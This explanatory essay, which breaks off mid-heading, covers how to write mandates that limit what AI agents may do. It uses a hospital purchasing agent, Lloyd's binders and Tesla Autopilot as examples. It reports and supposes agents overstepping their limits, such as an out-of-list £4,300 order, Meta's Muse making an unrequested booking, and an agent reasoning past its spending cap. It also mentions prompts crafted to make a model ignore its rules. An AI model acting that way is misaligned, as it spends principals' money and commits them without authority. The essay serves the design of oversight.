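# Mandates for autonomous systems: delegating authority with a set scope, duration and point of escalation

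## What a mandate is and how it differs from a permission

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment account. Whoever deploys one has to decide beforehand what it may do unsupervised. Organisations have long made the same decision about people. A company lets a buyer sign contracts up to a certain sum, and an insurer lets an outside firm accept certain risks in its name. The plainest of the many names for this arrangement is a mandate, which is a recorded grant of authority with a scope, limits, a duration, a point at which the holder must stop and ask, and a way to withdraw it. The principal is the person or organisation whose authority is delegated, and the delegate is the person, firm or system that acts under that authority.

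### The parts of a mandate

Take an invented case, a hospital that wants an AI agent to keep its storerooms full. The hospital is the principal, the agent is the delegate, and the mandate reads:

> The purchasing agent may reorder supplies from the 12 suppliers on the approved list. No order may exceed £2,000, and the total for a month may not exceed £20,000. This authority lasts 90 days. The agent must ask before it substitutes one product for another. The head of procurement may withdraw this authority at any time.

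The scope is the kind of action the mandate covers and the conditions that apply. Here the action is reordering, and the condition is that the supplier is listed. The word "reorder" confines the agent to things the hospital already buys. A mandate permits only what it lists, so the agent may not return goods, negotiate a discount contract or add a thirteenth supplier, even though the text mentions none of these. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), a vendor's draft format for machine-readable mandates, makes this a rule of the checking procedure. Software must deny any action that the mandate's detailed grants do not address, and may not leave it "pending" for somebody to approve.

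The £2,000 cap on each order is a per-action limit, and the £20,000 cap on the month is a cumulative limit. The mandate needs both, because without the monthly cap an agent stuck in a loop could place £2,000 orders all night, and without the cap on each order one mistyped quantity could use up the month's budget. The word "month" is still ambiguous. If it means any 30 days, the agent can spend at most £60,000 over the 90-day mandate. If it means a calendar month, a mandate that begins in mid-January includes parts of four months, and the agent can spend up to £80,000.

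The authority ends after 90 days whether or not anybody remembers it. Revocation, the withdrawal of a mandate before it expires, depends on somebody noticing a reason to act. A hospital needs expiry as well as revocation because people forget to withdraw mandates.

The rule on substitutes is the escalation boundary, the point at which the delegate must obtain a decision from someone with more authority. *Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, distinguishes hard constraints from escalating ones. An action that crosses a hard constraint falls outside the mandate, while one that crosses an escalating constraint goes back to the principal for a fresh decision. Under the hospital's spending caps, the agent cannot place a £2,100 order at all, but it can ask the head of procurement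 to approve a different brand of glove. The hospital's terms don't specify what the agent does if nobody answers.

The law of agency had this form long before software did. In a power of attorney, one person authorises another in writing to act for them, in everything or in a single matter such as the sale of a house. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which the principal has conferred in words or by implication, from apparent authority, which arises when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to believe that the agent may act. A human buyer with actual authority up to £2,000 who signs for £5,000 has exceeded it, but the hospital may still owe the supplier the money.

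The parallel with AI is limited. Software is not a legal person, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense, and nobody can sue it for overstepping. The threat of a legal claim or of losing a job helps keep a human buyer within the limits, but software has to be kept within them by other means.

### Permissions, licences, consents and prompts

Organisations usually give software authority through a standing access permission. The hospital's IT department creates an account for the agent on the purchasing system and ticks "create purchase orders". OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one application act on a user's behalf in another, works similarly. The user grants a "scope", such as the right to read a calendar. Yossif objects that a scope describes a class of operations but doesn't specify a price, a counterparty or a point of escalation. An order for £90 of gloves and an order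 for a £90,000 scanner belong to the same class, so both would pass the same scope check.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, are more hopeful about existing protocols. They propose extending OAuth 2.0 and its companion for identity, OpenID Connect, with credentials that name the user, the agent and the restrictions on it. They think this need not differ much in practice from how a calendar application gets access today. Their position and Yossif's are closer than they look, because Yossif accepts that scopes are necessary infrastructure, and South and colleagues want explicit spending limits on top of the login. Both put the £2,000 limit where a party other than the agent can check it.

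A licence to operate is different from both a mandate and a permission. A regulator or professional body grants it on the basis of fitness, allowing a person to dispense medicines or a vehicle to use the road. It does not authorise the holder to act on anyone's behalf. A registered pharmacist still needs the hospital's approval to order stock on its account. Similarly, if some body issued a safety certificate for a purchasing agent, the certificate would not settle whether the agent could spend the hospital's £2,000. A mandate cannot replace a missing licence either, because a principal cannot delegate a power that the law reserves for somebody qualified.

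The consumer agents of late 2026 mostly rely on one-off consent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced a way for the company's personal agents, called dots, to make payments without access to the user's card details. It was offered first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Hiding the card number protects the card but doesn't limit what the agent may buy, so OpenAI also requires a security check on every purchase. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with something like a face or fingerprint scan.

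Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September, follows a similar rule in Britain. A shopper can set it to look for a gift and close the app while it compares options, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that the agent must get fresh approval for each purchase. That approval is a consent, and it is still required when the shopper has stored a card and given the agent a standing permission by linking a shop account.

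Consent of this kind is strong where it applies, because the person sees the actual item and price, but it covers only that purchase. A hospital that places a hundred small orders a month would need a member of staff to approve each one, so it would gain only a faster way of filling in forms. People who approve a hundred routine requests also tend to stop reading them, a problem that South discusses as consent fatigue in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation.

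The question is urgent now because the companies do not intend to keep requiring approval for each purchase. Steele describes the goal of ChatGPT Wallet as agents that ultimately have more control. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were building a system in which users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, so that agents can eventually pay without the user checking out every time. Those settings provide limits, scope and an escalation boundary, which make up most of a mandate. It is less clear whether the public wants one. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

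The hospital could instead rely on an instruction in the prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do, such as "never spend more than £2,000 on one order". South and colleagues describe a user who pastes credit card details into an agent's prompt and tells it to keep to a budget when it books a flight. The budget then holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody attacks it with text written to make it ignore its rules.

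A subtler weakness is that the agent has to interpret its own limits. South's whitepaper points out that people instruct agents through forwarded email threads, scanned invoices and voice commands, and that the agent must work out from these how far its authority extends. If a supplier writes that the minimum order is now £2,500, an agent with only a prompt might reason that the hospital would surely want the gloves.

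The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, takes the same view. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to block a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it, and adds that safeguards in prompts tend to vary from one user to the next. IMDA allows an exception for risks that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a safeguard that uses a model can work better. The hospital's mandate contains terms of both sorts. Software can compare £2,100 with £2,000, but deciding whether a glove in a slightly thicker material counts as a substitute may take judgement. It still makes sense to put the terms in the prompt so that the agent plans around them, provided something else enforces them.

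### The authorised agent and the authorised action

Yossif's draft distinguishes the moment when a person states an intent and authorises an agent from the moment, perhaps weeks later, when the agent acts and the person is absent by design. One authorisation may govern thousands of actions. With valid credentials, the agent can show that somebody once gave it authority, but not that a particular order, from a particular supplier at a particular price, is within what that person agreed to.

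Suppose on day 40 the hospital's agent finds a better price on surgical drapes and orders £4,300 worth from a firm not on the list. Its account is valid, its session is live and it has the right to create orders. If the purchasing system checks only those things, the order goes through, and the log shows a purchase by an authorised agent. Yossif calls this a confused-deputy condition, after an old computer security term for a program that misuses authority it legitimately holds.

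PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports what looks like a case of an agent acting outside its mandate. Meta employees told the company that Muse had taken actions they did not request, including a booking. These are staff complaints about a new product, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. But the users had chosen to run the agent, so its right to act for them was not the issue. The incident also suggests a weakness in approval rules that apply only at checkout, since many bookings require no payment when they are made and never reach a checkout.

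Better records are of limited help. As Yossif notes, an audit log is written after the action by the same system that carried it out, so an outsider has to rely on that system's own account. South's whitepaper adds that logs often don't distinguish an agent's request from one the user made in person, and proposes a credential that names both the user and the agent. With that credential, the hospital could establish who acted for whom, but not whether the drapes were within the mandate.

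South and colleagues ask for more with what they call authenticated delegation, which lets an outside party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific actions it attempts. They also want the credential to list the agent's limitations. In one of their examples, an AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials and gets access to everything a doctor would see. One of the files is a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. The agent's access was valid, but it was unfit for part of the job, and the portal had no way to detect this.

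For the gap between agent and action, Yossif lists what any remedy would have to do:

- bind the details of each action to the signed mandate, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed after the check
- let a verifier, meaning a party or program other than the agent, decide whether the action is inside the mandate, with the same answer every time
- treat anything it cannot positively show to be inside as outside
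- leave evidence that an independent party can check without trusting the system that acted
- work for any kind of action and any message format
- send borderline actions back to the principal without sending all of them

Signed payment mandates, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, do some of this for purchases, but Yossif is also concerned with data exports, clinical actions and messages that an agent sends in somebody's name.

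The draft proposes no mechanism and the IETF has not adopted it, so its value depends on its argument. The argument is sound, but the gap is larger in some systems than in others. A purchasing system that refuses any order over £2,000 from a given account already closes part of it, and finance departments have long set such limits for human staff. The gap widens when the agent leaves that system, for instance to pay by card on a supplier's website that has no record of the 12 names or the month's spending.

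Yossif's requirement that the same action and mandate produce the same verdict at any verifier also needs revising, because the hospital's monthly cap means it can't be met as worded. The same £2,000 order is within the mandate if the agent has spent £15,000 that month, but outside it if the agent has spent £19,000. The verifier also needs the running total, and if there are two verifiers, both need the same total.

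A check can correctly find that an order is within the mandate even though the hospital no longer wants it. If the nurses discover on day 60 that a brand of glove tears, the next reorder of that glove still satisfies every term. The mandate is then stale, meaning that it remains formally valid although the facts or wishes behind it have changed. Checking the order against the mandate's text cannot detect this, so the hospital has to rely on expiry and revocation.

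### What Singapore's framework asks for

Official guidance has begun to describe authority for AI agents in much these terms. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes IMDA's framework, presented at Davos in January, as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies. As guidance, it mostly sets out what organisations "should" or "could" do.

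Under IMDA's text, an agent's authorisations should generally be limited in scope, bound to a period or a session, and non-transferable. They should give only the privileges the task needs, with explicit routes for requesting more. As a rule of thumb, a person should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own, and the organisation should record each delegation. If the hospital's head of procurement may sign only up to £1,500, the £2,000 cap is void from the start, and somebody more senior has to grant it. Because the mandate doesn't mention sub-delegation, IMDA's default would stop the agent from passing its authority to another agent.

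IMDA acknowledges that current systems fall short of this. Most work with fixed scopes defined in advance, and most assume one identifiable individual behind each account, which fits badly when an agent serves several people or creates further agents. IMDA's fullest example of a working mandate comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources issues the agent a signed credential. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the bank transfer, set at base salary plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against these terms, blocks whatever falls outside them and logs the attempt. The company is describing its own system, and payroll is an easy case because the right total is nearly known in advance, but the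 example does show that people can write a mandate's terms precisely enough for a machine to enforce them.

### Two tests for a mandate

A mandate can fail by not limiting the harm an agent can do, or by leaving the agent too little freedom to be worth granting. Requiring approval for every purchase limits harm but leaves little freedom, while handing over a login with no other restrictions does the reverse. Yossif sees the same danger in a single mandate's escalation boundary. If the agent rarely reaches the boundary, the hard limits are the only real protection, and if it reaches the boundary constantly, delegation turns back into approval of each action.

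The hospital's mandate limits spending to £60,000 or £80,000, depending on what "month" means. It limits other harms less well. A spending cap doesn't stop a ward from running out of cannulas while the listed product is out of stock and the agent waits for an answer about a substitute. With £20,000, the agent can place ten orders at the maximum or a hundred at £200 without a signature. That is a useful amount of work to delegate, unless shortages are so common that the agent has to ask about a substitute on every third order.

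How much freedom a mandate can safely give an agent depends heavily on whether someone can undo the agent's mistakes. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's framework, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, errors would be minor and fully reversible, so the agent now settles them without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the product it is describing, and mistakes with IT requests tend to do little lasting harm. IMDA notes that actions are harder to reverse once they create obligations to others, as a sale does, so a purchasing agent has less room for error than one that resets passwords.

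## A complete mandate clause by clause: delegated underwriting at Lloyd's of London

The hospital's mandate is five sentences long, while the standard contract by which insurers at Lloyd's of London let other firms insure people in their name has 42 sections and a schedule of blanks to fill in at the back. Much of the extra length covers events that the hospital's mandate leaves out, such as the delegate going bankrupt or its best employee leaving.

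Lloyd's is a marketplace rather than a single insurer. Its members provide capital in groups called syndicates, each run by a firm called a managing agent. A syndicate that wants to insure small shops in Portugal may have no staff who know the trade there, so it authorises a local firm, called a coverholder, to accept risks for it. Accepting a risk is called binding it, because from then on the syndicate must pay any valid claim. The contract between the syndicate and the coverholder is a binding authority agreement, or binder. About 29% of the market's business came through binders in 2013, according to Insurance Post's *LMA unveils new binding authority agreements*.

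The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the managing agents, publishes model contracts. Its model for coverholders outside the United States and Canada is the *Binding Authority Agreement* (2018). The text is the same for every coverholder, and the schedule holds the names and numbers for each deal. Lloyd's *Wording expectations for contracts of delegation*, updated in September 2026, recommends the LMA models but lets most managing agents write their own.

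### What the coverholder may insure

The schedule lists the classes of business the coverholder may bind. A separate section excludes war, nuclear and financial guarantee risks, among others, unless the schedule specifically provides for them. The coverholder already has no authority outside the listed classes, but the exclusions are useful because someone could read a broad class such as "commercial property" to include war damage to a warehouse. In its *Guidance Notes* (2013) to the previous edition, the LMA similarly warns against writing "All Risks" without saying risks of what.

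The territory clause has three entries: where the risk is, where the customer is based and where the cover applies. All three differ for a photographer who lives in Lisbon, rents a studio in Madrid and carries cameras around the world. The clause is meant to prevent insuring somebody in a country where Lloyd's has no licence to do so.

The schedule also caps the sum insured on any one policy and the total premium the coverholder may take in. Where one event could cause many losses, it caps the combined exposure too, because a coverholder could stay well within the premium cap while insuring every house on one stretch of coast. The schedule fixes how the coverholder must calculate premiums, because halving its prices would let it take on twice as many risks before reaching the premium cap.

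The coverholder must also warn the underwriters before it reaches the premium cap. If the cap is £5 million and the schedule sets the warning level at 80%, the coverholder must notify the underwriters promptly once total premium looks likely to pass £4 million. This gives the underwriters time to raise the cap or slow the business down.

A coverholder must refer some risks to the underwriters before binding them, which the market calls "prior submit". The model contains no standard list of such risks, so the parties write the procedure into the schedule. Its default rules for claims are more detailed. A coverholder with claims authority can settle claims up to a set sum, but must refer larger ones and any it has doubts about. It must also refer any claim it thinks the underwriters should deny, however small, probably because a wrongful refusal can bring a lawsuit or a complaint to the regulator,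 which may cost more than the claim.

### Who holds the authority, and for how long

The authority doesn't start on the date in the schedule unless the underwriters have received a signed copy. Lloyd's *Oversight and Monitoring of Contracts of Delegation of underwriting authority* (2026) also requires the managing agent to register the binder on the market's systems before the authority starts. These steps stop a coverholder from issuing policies while the parties are still arguing over the terms.

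The schedule names the people who control the binder, bind risks, issue documents and settle claims. The coverholder must notify the underwriters if one of them leaves, or if a holiday or illness is likely to impair the work and no other named person can step in. Without this clause, the coverholder would keep its authority after losing the person whose skill had justified it. For call centres, the LMA allows the schedule to name a manager who authorises other staff on terms the underwriters have agreed.

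The coverholder may not pass on its power to bind, even to one of its own branch offices. It may hand over other work, such as claims handling, only under a written contract that the underwriters also sign. The reasons Lloyd's gives in its index of current guidance include sub-delegation without the managing agent's knowledge and breaches of tax and regulatory rules. Where the market wants a chain of coverholders, Lloyd's *Master Coverholder Arrangements and Master Broker Arrangements*, in force from January 2027, requires Lloyd's underwriters to sign the contract with each coverholder.

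Outsiders need a way to tell who has authority. The model forbids a coverholder to present itself as having more authority than the binder grants, and Lloyd's publishes a list of approved coverholders. A template letter, *Confirmation of Authority*, can be used to confirm a particular binder to a third party.

A binder usually lasts up to 12 months, or 18 at most with extensions, according to the LMA's 2013 notes, and it can't renew automatically. Every policy has to start while the binder is in force, and the schedule limits how many days ahead the coverholder may bind one. The LMA advises that this limit be no longer than the notice period for cancelling the binder. Otherwise a coverholder under notice might already have committed the underwriters to policies that start after its authority has ended.

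Lloyd's has since relaxed the time limit. Its *Continuous contracts wordings* permits binders with no end date, provided the premium cap resets each 1 January and is reduced proportionally for a part year. That wording avoids the ambiguity in the hospital's "month". Lloyd's also suggests performance targets, with a right to terminate if the coverholder misses one and can't put it right within 30 days. These targets are advisory, and a managing agent that omits them from a continuous contract has neither an annual renewal to prompt a review of the coverholder nor a contractual test of its performance.

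### Reports, audits and the money

The coverholder sends the underwriters regular lists, called bordereaux, of the risks it has written, the premiums paid and any claims it handles. The coverholder must report even when it has done no business, so that the underwriters can tell a quiet month from a missing report.

If a coverholder reports quarterly and has 30 days to submit each bordereau, it need not tell the underwriters about a policy bound on 1 January until 30 April. It could misprice a risk in January and repeat the error for four months before anyone outside the firm had the data to notice. In its *Delegated Underwriting Guidance*, Lloyd's now encourages managing agents to favour coverholders whose data reporting is moving towards near real time.

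Because the coverholder compiles the lists itself, the underwriters also have a right of audit. They own the records, which the coverholder must keep for at least seven years, and may inspect both the records and the coverholder's electronic systems at any time during business hours. An auditor can check a bordereau against the application forms and find, for example, a house listed as brick that the applicant described as timber.

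The coverholder keeps premiums in a bank account separate from its own money and may not invest them without consent. If the coverholder becomes insolvent, this protects the underwriters and policyholders from its other creditors.

### Ending the authority

Either side can end the binder by giving notice. It ends automatically if the coverholder becomes insolvent or loses its licence, unless the underwriters agree otherwise in writing. The underwriters can also end it immediately after any breach, certain criminal convictions or a takeover of the coverholder. The coverholder has to report most of these events itself, since it will usually know of them first.

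Even notice of immediate termination has to be delivered by hand or by a service that provides proof of delivery. That suits two firms that exchange papers every month or quarter, but an autonomous purchasing agent that can place an order every few seconds could do a lot of damage before the notice arrived.

After termination, the coverholder can't write new business, but it must normally keep servicing existing policies until they expire and every claim is resolved, a period the market calls run-off. The underwriters can move this work to another firm, and Lloyd's expects them to if the coverholder is no longer fit to do it. The hospital's mandate doesn't provide for run-off. If the head of procurement withdraws the agent's authority on day 50, nobody is responsible for chasing the deliveries it has already ordered or disputing a wrong invoice.

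### Failures of supervision

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, reviewed the wider general insurance market in *Delegated authority* (2015). It examined arrangements at intermediaries and, according to the law firm CMS's *FCA Thematic Review identifies deficiencies in compliance of outsourcing arrangements*, at 12 insurers. Some insurers had chosen delegates without checking how they would treat customers, and some had not considered whether their own products offered fair value and service. The FCA also found that firms did too little to oversee how products performed and were not treating delegated authority as outsourcing, which would have brought stricter duties of supervision.

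These are mostly failures by the principal. Better drafting would not have fixed them, because a right to audit has no effect unless someone carries out an audit. The review is old, and the FCA has marked it as historical. It also focused on customers, so it is weak evidence of how much money insurers lost through bad delegation.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers' financial soundness, set out its priorities for the year in a letter to chief executives (Truran and Khan, 2026, *Insurance Supervision*). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the PRA wants strong monitoring of delegated underwriting and a plan for leaving unprofitable arrangements. Insurance Post's *PRA warns insurers over MGA optimism and oversight gaps* reports that Khan also found some insurers too optimistic about future business from managing general agents, firms that underwrite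 on insurers' behalf. An insurer that expects too much profit from a delegate may see less reason to plan for ending the arrangement.

Lloyd's current rules make the managing agent responsible for much of the work. It must escalate serious problems to someone with the power to act, record the decision and keep monitoring until evidence shows that the remedy has worked. Before it extends a fixed-term binder, it should be able to show that the arrangement is still suitable. A hospital that issued a careful mandate but never read the order log would meet none of these standards.

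### Algorithms that accept risks

The model agreement already has a clause that lets a coverholder bind through an automated online system if the underwriters have agreed to it in writing. The schedule must still name a human with authority to bind. The clause doesn't settle whether a new version of the system needs fresh agreement, even though the coverholder must report the departure of a named underwriter. The hospital has the same problem if its supplier replaces the language model inside the purchasing agent.

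Lloyd's has more detailed advice for what it calls Digital Follow. Several syndicates often share one risk, with a lead underwriter setting the terms and others following for a share. In Digital Follow, rules or an algorithm decide which risks a syndicate follows. Lloyd's calls this "dual delegation", because the syndicate relies on both the lead's judgement and whoever operates the model. It advises managing agents to control versions, assign responsibility for updates, and record the data and rules behind each decision. They should also have referral triggers, overrides and a way to pause the system. Although the guidance is not binding, Lloyd's is firm that the managing agent stays responsible for the results however much it automates.

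The LMA has widened the standard coverholder audit to cover AI risks. The documents listed in its guidance, LMA (2025), include the coverholder's AI procedures and any AI insurance policy. Both are marked "if in place", so a coverholder with neither can apparently just say so. The LMA's *AI Adoption Toolkit* (2026) offers principles and templates for managing agents rather than coverholders. All 39 responses to the LMA's survey on AI risk, LMA (2026), came from managing agents and syndicates. The respondents represent over 60% of the market's capacity, but their answers are poor evidence of what coverholders do with AI.

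The LMA also wants software to be able to read the binder itself. Its *DA Structure Chart 2026* (2026) assigns one working group to design a contract whose words, as well as numbers, start out as structured data. Insurance Insider's *LMA launches consultation on computable contracts* reports an LMA consultation on wording for a Computable Binding Authority Agreement.

### The hospital's mandate beside the binder

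The hospital could easily copy several of the missing clauses. The one on prices may be the most useful, since the hospital's mandate lets the agent pay £40 for a £4 box of gloves as long as the order stays under £2,000.

The clauses that give the coverholder something to lose are harder to copy. The underwriters pay the claims on the risks it binds, so commission on volume alone would reward the coverholder for insuring almost anyone. Many binders therefore add a profit commission, which depends on how the business turns out. *Lloyd's Market Association publishes new model wording* (2025) links the association's latest profit clauses partly to a rise in claims that take years to emerge, which can turn an apparent profit into a loss. The coverholder must also refund commission on cancelled policies and carry insurance against its own negligence. If it performs badly, it may lose the binder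 and find other insurers reluctant to offer one.

None of these pressures works on software, so the hospital would have to apply them to the company that supplies the agent, for instance by asking for an indemnity or tying the company's fee to results. But one hospital's bad month would hurt a supplier with thousands of customers less than losing its main binder would hurt a small coverholder.

| Clause in the binder | What it guards against | Hospital's purchasing mandate |
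|---|---|---|
| Signature and registration before use | Acting on unsettled terms | Missing; the hospital could keep the account locked until it signs |
| Classes of business and exclusions | Unfamiliar or ruinous risks | Reorders only |
| Territory | Unlicensed business | Nearest equivalent is the list of 12 suppliers |
| Maximum sum insured | One very large loss | £2,000 an order |
| Premium income limit | Growth beyond the underwriters' plans | £20,000 a month |
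| Warning before the premium limit | A sudden stop, or a late surprise | Missing; an alert at £16,000 would do |
| Limit on combined exposure | Many losses from one event | Missing; a cap on reliance on one supplier would be similar |
| Premium calculation | Underpricing | Missing; needs a ceiling on unit prices |
| Period | Authority that nobody reviews | 90 days |
| Prior submit and claims referral | Decisions beyond the delegate's competence | Ask before substituting a product |
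| Named persons | Loss of the people whose skill justified the grant | No ready counterpart for the agent's skill; the hospital could specify the model version and name a supervisor |
| Ban on further delegation | Unknown firms using the authority | Not stated |
| Bordereaux | Problems that go unseen | Missing; the purchasing system could report each order at once |
| Audit and ownership of records | False or careless reports | Missing |
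| Separate bank account | The delegate's insolvency | No ready counterpart, since the agent owns no money and has no creditors |
| Termination | Continued use of authority after trust has gone | Withdrawal by the head of procurement at any time |
| Run-off | Abandoned customers and claims | Missing; needs a person to take over open orders |
| Indemnity insurance | A negligent delegate that can't pay | No ready counterpart; only the supplier or the hospital could insure |
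| Profit commission and refunds | Volume at the expense of quality | No ready counterpart |
| Termination for insolvency, conviction or loss of licence | A delegate no longer fit to act | No ready counterpart, though the supplier's insolvency could be a trigger |
| The coverholder's reputation (a pressure outside the contract) | Carelessness that no clause foresees | No ready counterpart |

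## Writing the scope: which actions, where and under what conditions

The hospital's scope is a single sentence that lets the agent reorder supplies from the 12 suppliers on the approved list. Whoever drafts such a sentence should first decide which acts to leave out, because no wording is good enough for some acts. They should then decide whether to list the remaining acts or describe them by their purpose, and finally which conditions must hold when the agent acts.

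### Acts to keep out of the mandate

The first acts to exclude from the scope are those beyond the principal's own authority, since no wording can confer a power the principal lacks. The law also requires some acts to be done by a particular person. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people in England and Wales make many decisions for an adult who can't make them, but it does not let them vote or consent to marriage in that adult's place. At the hospital, the agent could fill in a ward's order to the pharmacy for morphine or another strong controlled drug, but British regulations require the nurse in charge or another person they name to sign it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must themselves judge whether it is lawful, and can't delegate that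 judgement to a machine.

Irreversible acts are harder to rule out as a class. A Lloyd's coverholder commits the underwriters every time it binds a risk, and the market depends on this. The cap on the sum insured makes that commitment tolerable. A ward can't return an opened box of gloves either, but the box costs only a few pounds. It makes more sense to exclude irreversible acts only where one mistake would do more harm than the principal could accept. For the hospital, these would include deleting purchase records, since nobody could then check what the agent had bought.

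### Lists and purposes

Suppose the hospital is choosing between three wordings for the rest. The agent may reorder the 300 product codes on an attached list. Or it may order any consumable except medicines, implants and equipment. Or it may order whatever the wards need to stay in stock. Leaving aside the rule on substitutes, the three wordings treat the same orders quite differently:

| Proposed order | List of allowed products | List of forbidden products | Purpose |
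|---|---|---|---|
| The usual latex-free glove, usual quantity | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Another latex-free brand, while the usual one is out of stock | Not allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A latex glove, while the usual one is out of stock | Not allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| Three years' supply of the usual glove at a discount | Allowed | Allowed | Probably not allowed |

The list of allowed products is the easiest to check, and it rules out mistakes that nobody anticipated. It is also the most work to maintain, because manufacturers discontinue products and change their codes. In a shortage, it can leave a ward without gloves even though a supplier has an acceptable brand in stock.

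A list of forbidden products is shorter than a list of permitted ones and leaves more room for unexpected needs, but the drafter has to foresee every bad order. A drafter might not think to forbid latex gloves, for example, until a nurse with an allergy had a reaction. A list of forbidden products suits work where the serious harms are few and well known. The Lloyd's binder uses exclusions only in addition to a list of permitted classes.

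The purpose clause gives the right result for the other brand, and it is the only one of the three that would stop the three-year order. Its weakness is that somebody has to interpret it. If the agent does, it sets its own limits and could use "what the wards need" to justify buying from a thirteenth supplier.

Company law suggests a way to combine a list with a purpose. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors must follow the company's constitution and use their powers only for the purposes for which they were given. A director can therefore follow the constitution and still breach the duty about purpose. The purpose limits the director's powers and never extends them. The hospital could likewise restrict the agent to the product list and use the purpose to rule out some orders for listed products, such as the three-year supply. But a court usually examines a director's purpose afterwards,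 with evidence, whereas the agent's orders have to be checked before they are placed. The hospital would do better to turn as much of the purpose as it can into rules that software can check, such as a limit of six weeks' stock.

Under the hospital's mandate, the agent has to ask whether "reorder gloves" covers a different brand during a shortage. The hospital could reduce these questions by having its infection control team approve two alternative gloves by product code. The agent could then order either one, but only when the supplier has reported the usual glove out of stock for more than five days. People would still have to compare gloves, but only once, before the shortage. A shortage of all three gloves would still go to a human.

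### Conditions that have to hold

That five-day rule ties the scope to a fact about the world, as the rules for automated vehicles do on a larger scale. SAE International, the engineering body behind the industry's levels of driving automation, defines a system's operational design domain in its standard J3016 (2021 edition) as the conditions in which the system is specifically designed to work. These can include places, weather, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. When Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, the car could drive itself only on suitable stretches of motorway and at no more than 60 km/h. Outside the domain, the car has to hand over to the driver or stop safely.

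The car can find some of these conditions on a map, but it has to detect others, such as rain, as it drives. A hospital's purchasing agent also has both kinds. Its list of suppliers is fixed in advance, but only the supplier knows whether a glove is out of stock. If the agent may buy a substitute when that happens, a supplier with a more expensive alternative has a reason to report a shortage. When a condition widens what an agent may do, the hospital should get the facts from someone who doesn't profit from the answer, or at least compare them with a second source.

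### Autopilot: a written scope that the car did not enforce

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to controlled-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes but can't order remedies, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in much the same way at Delray Beach, Florida, again on a road with crossing traffic.

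Tesla told the NTSB that limits of this kind don't apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where to use it. This argument has some merit, since the driver is legally in charge and can see the road. But carmakers could already enforce such a limit. Super Cruise, which General Motors launched in 2017, worked only on highways the company had mapped.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator with power over recalls, reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver's attention were too weak for a system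 that allowed such wide use. The crash counts don't account for distance driven, so they can't show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla's claim that its cars crash less often on Autopilot doesn't show that Autopilot makes driving safer either, because people use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile anyway.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways. The update still let drivers use the feature off those highways, but suspended it for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked, citing later crashes and noting that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily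 reverse that part.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death in Key Largo, where a car on Autopilot ran through a T-junction. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. In January 2026 Tesla removed Autopilot as a standard feature of new cars in the United States and Canada.

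In these crashes, the drivers who had delegated the steering were the ones who went outside the scope. The hospital should expect the same from its own staff. A ward manager who is short of dressings may well tell the agent to try a firm that isn't on the list. A purchasing system that accepts orders only for the 12 listed suppliers would stop this, and the manager would have to ask procurement to change the list.

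### Margins around a drone's flight

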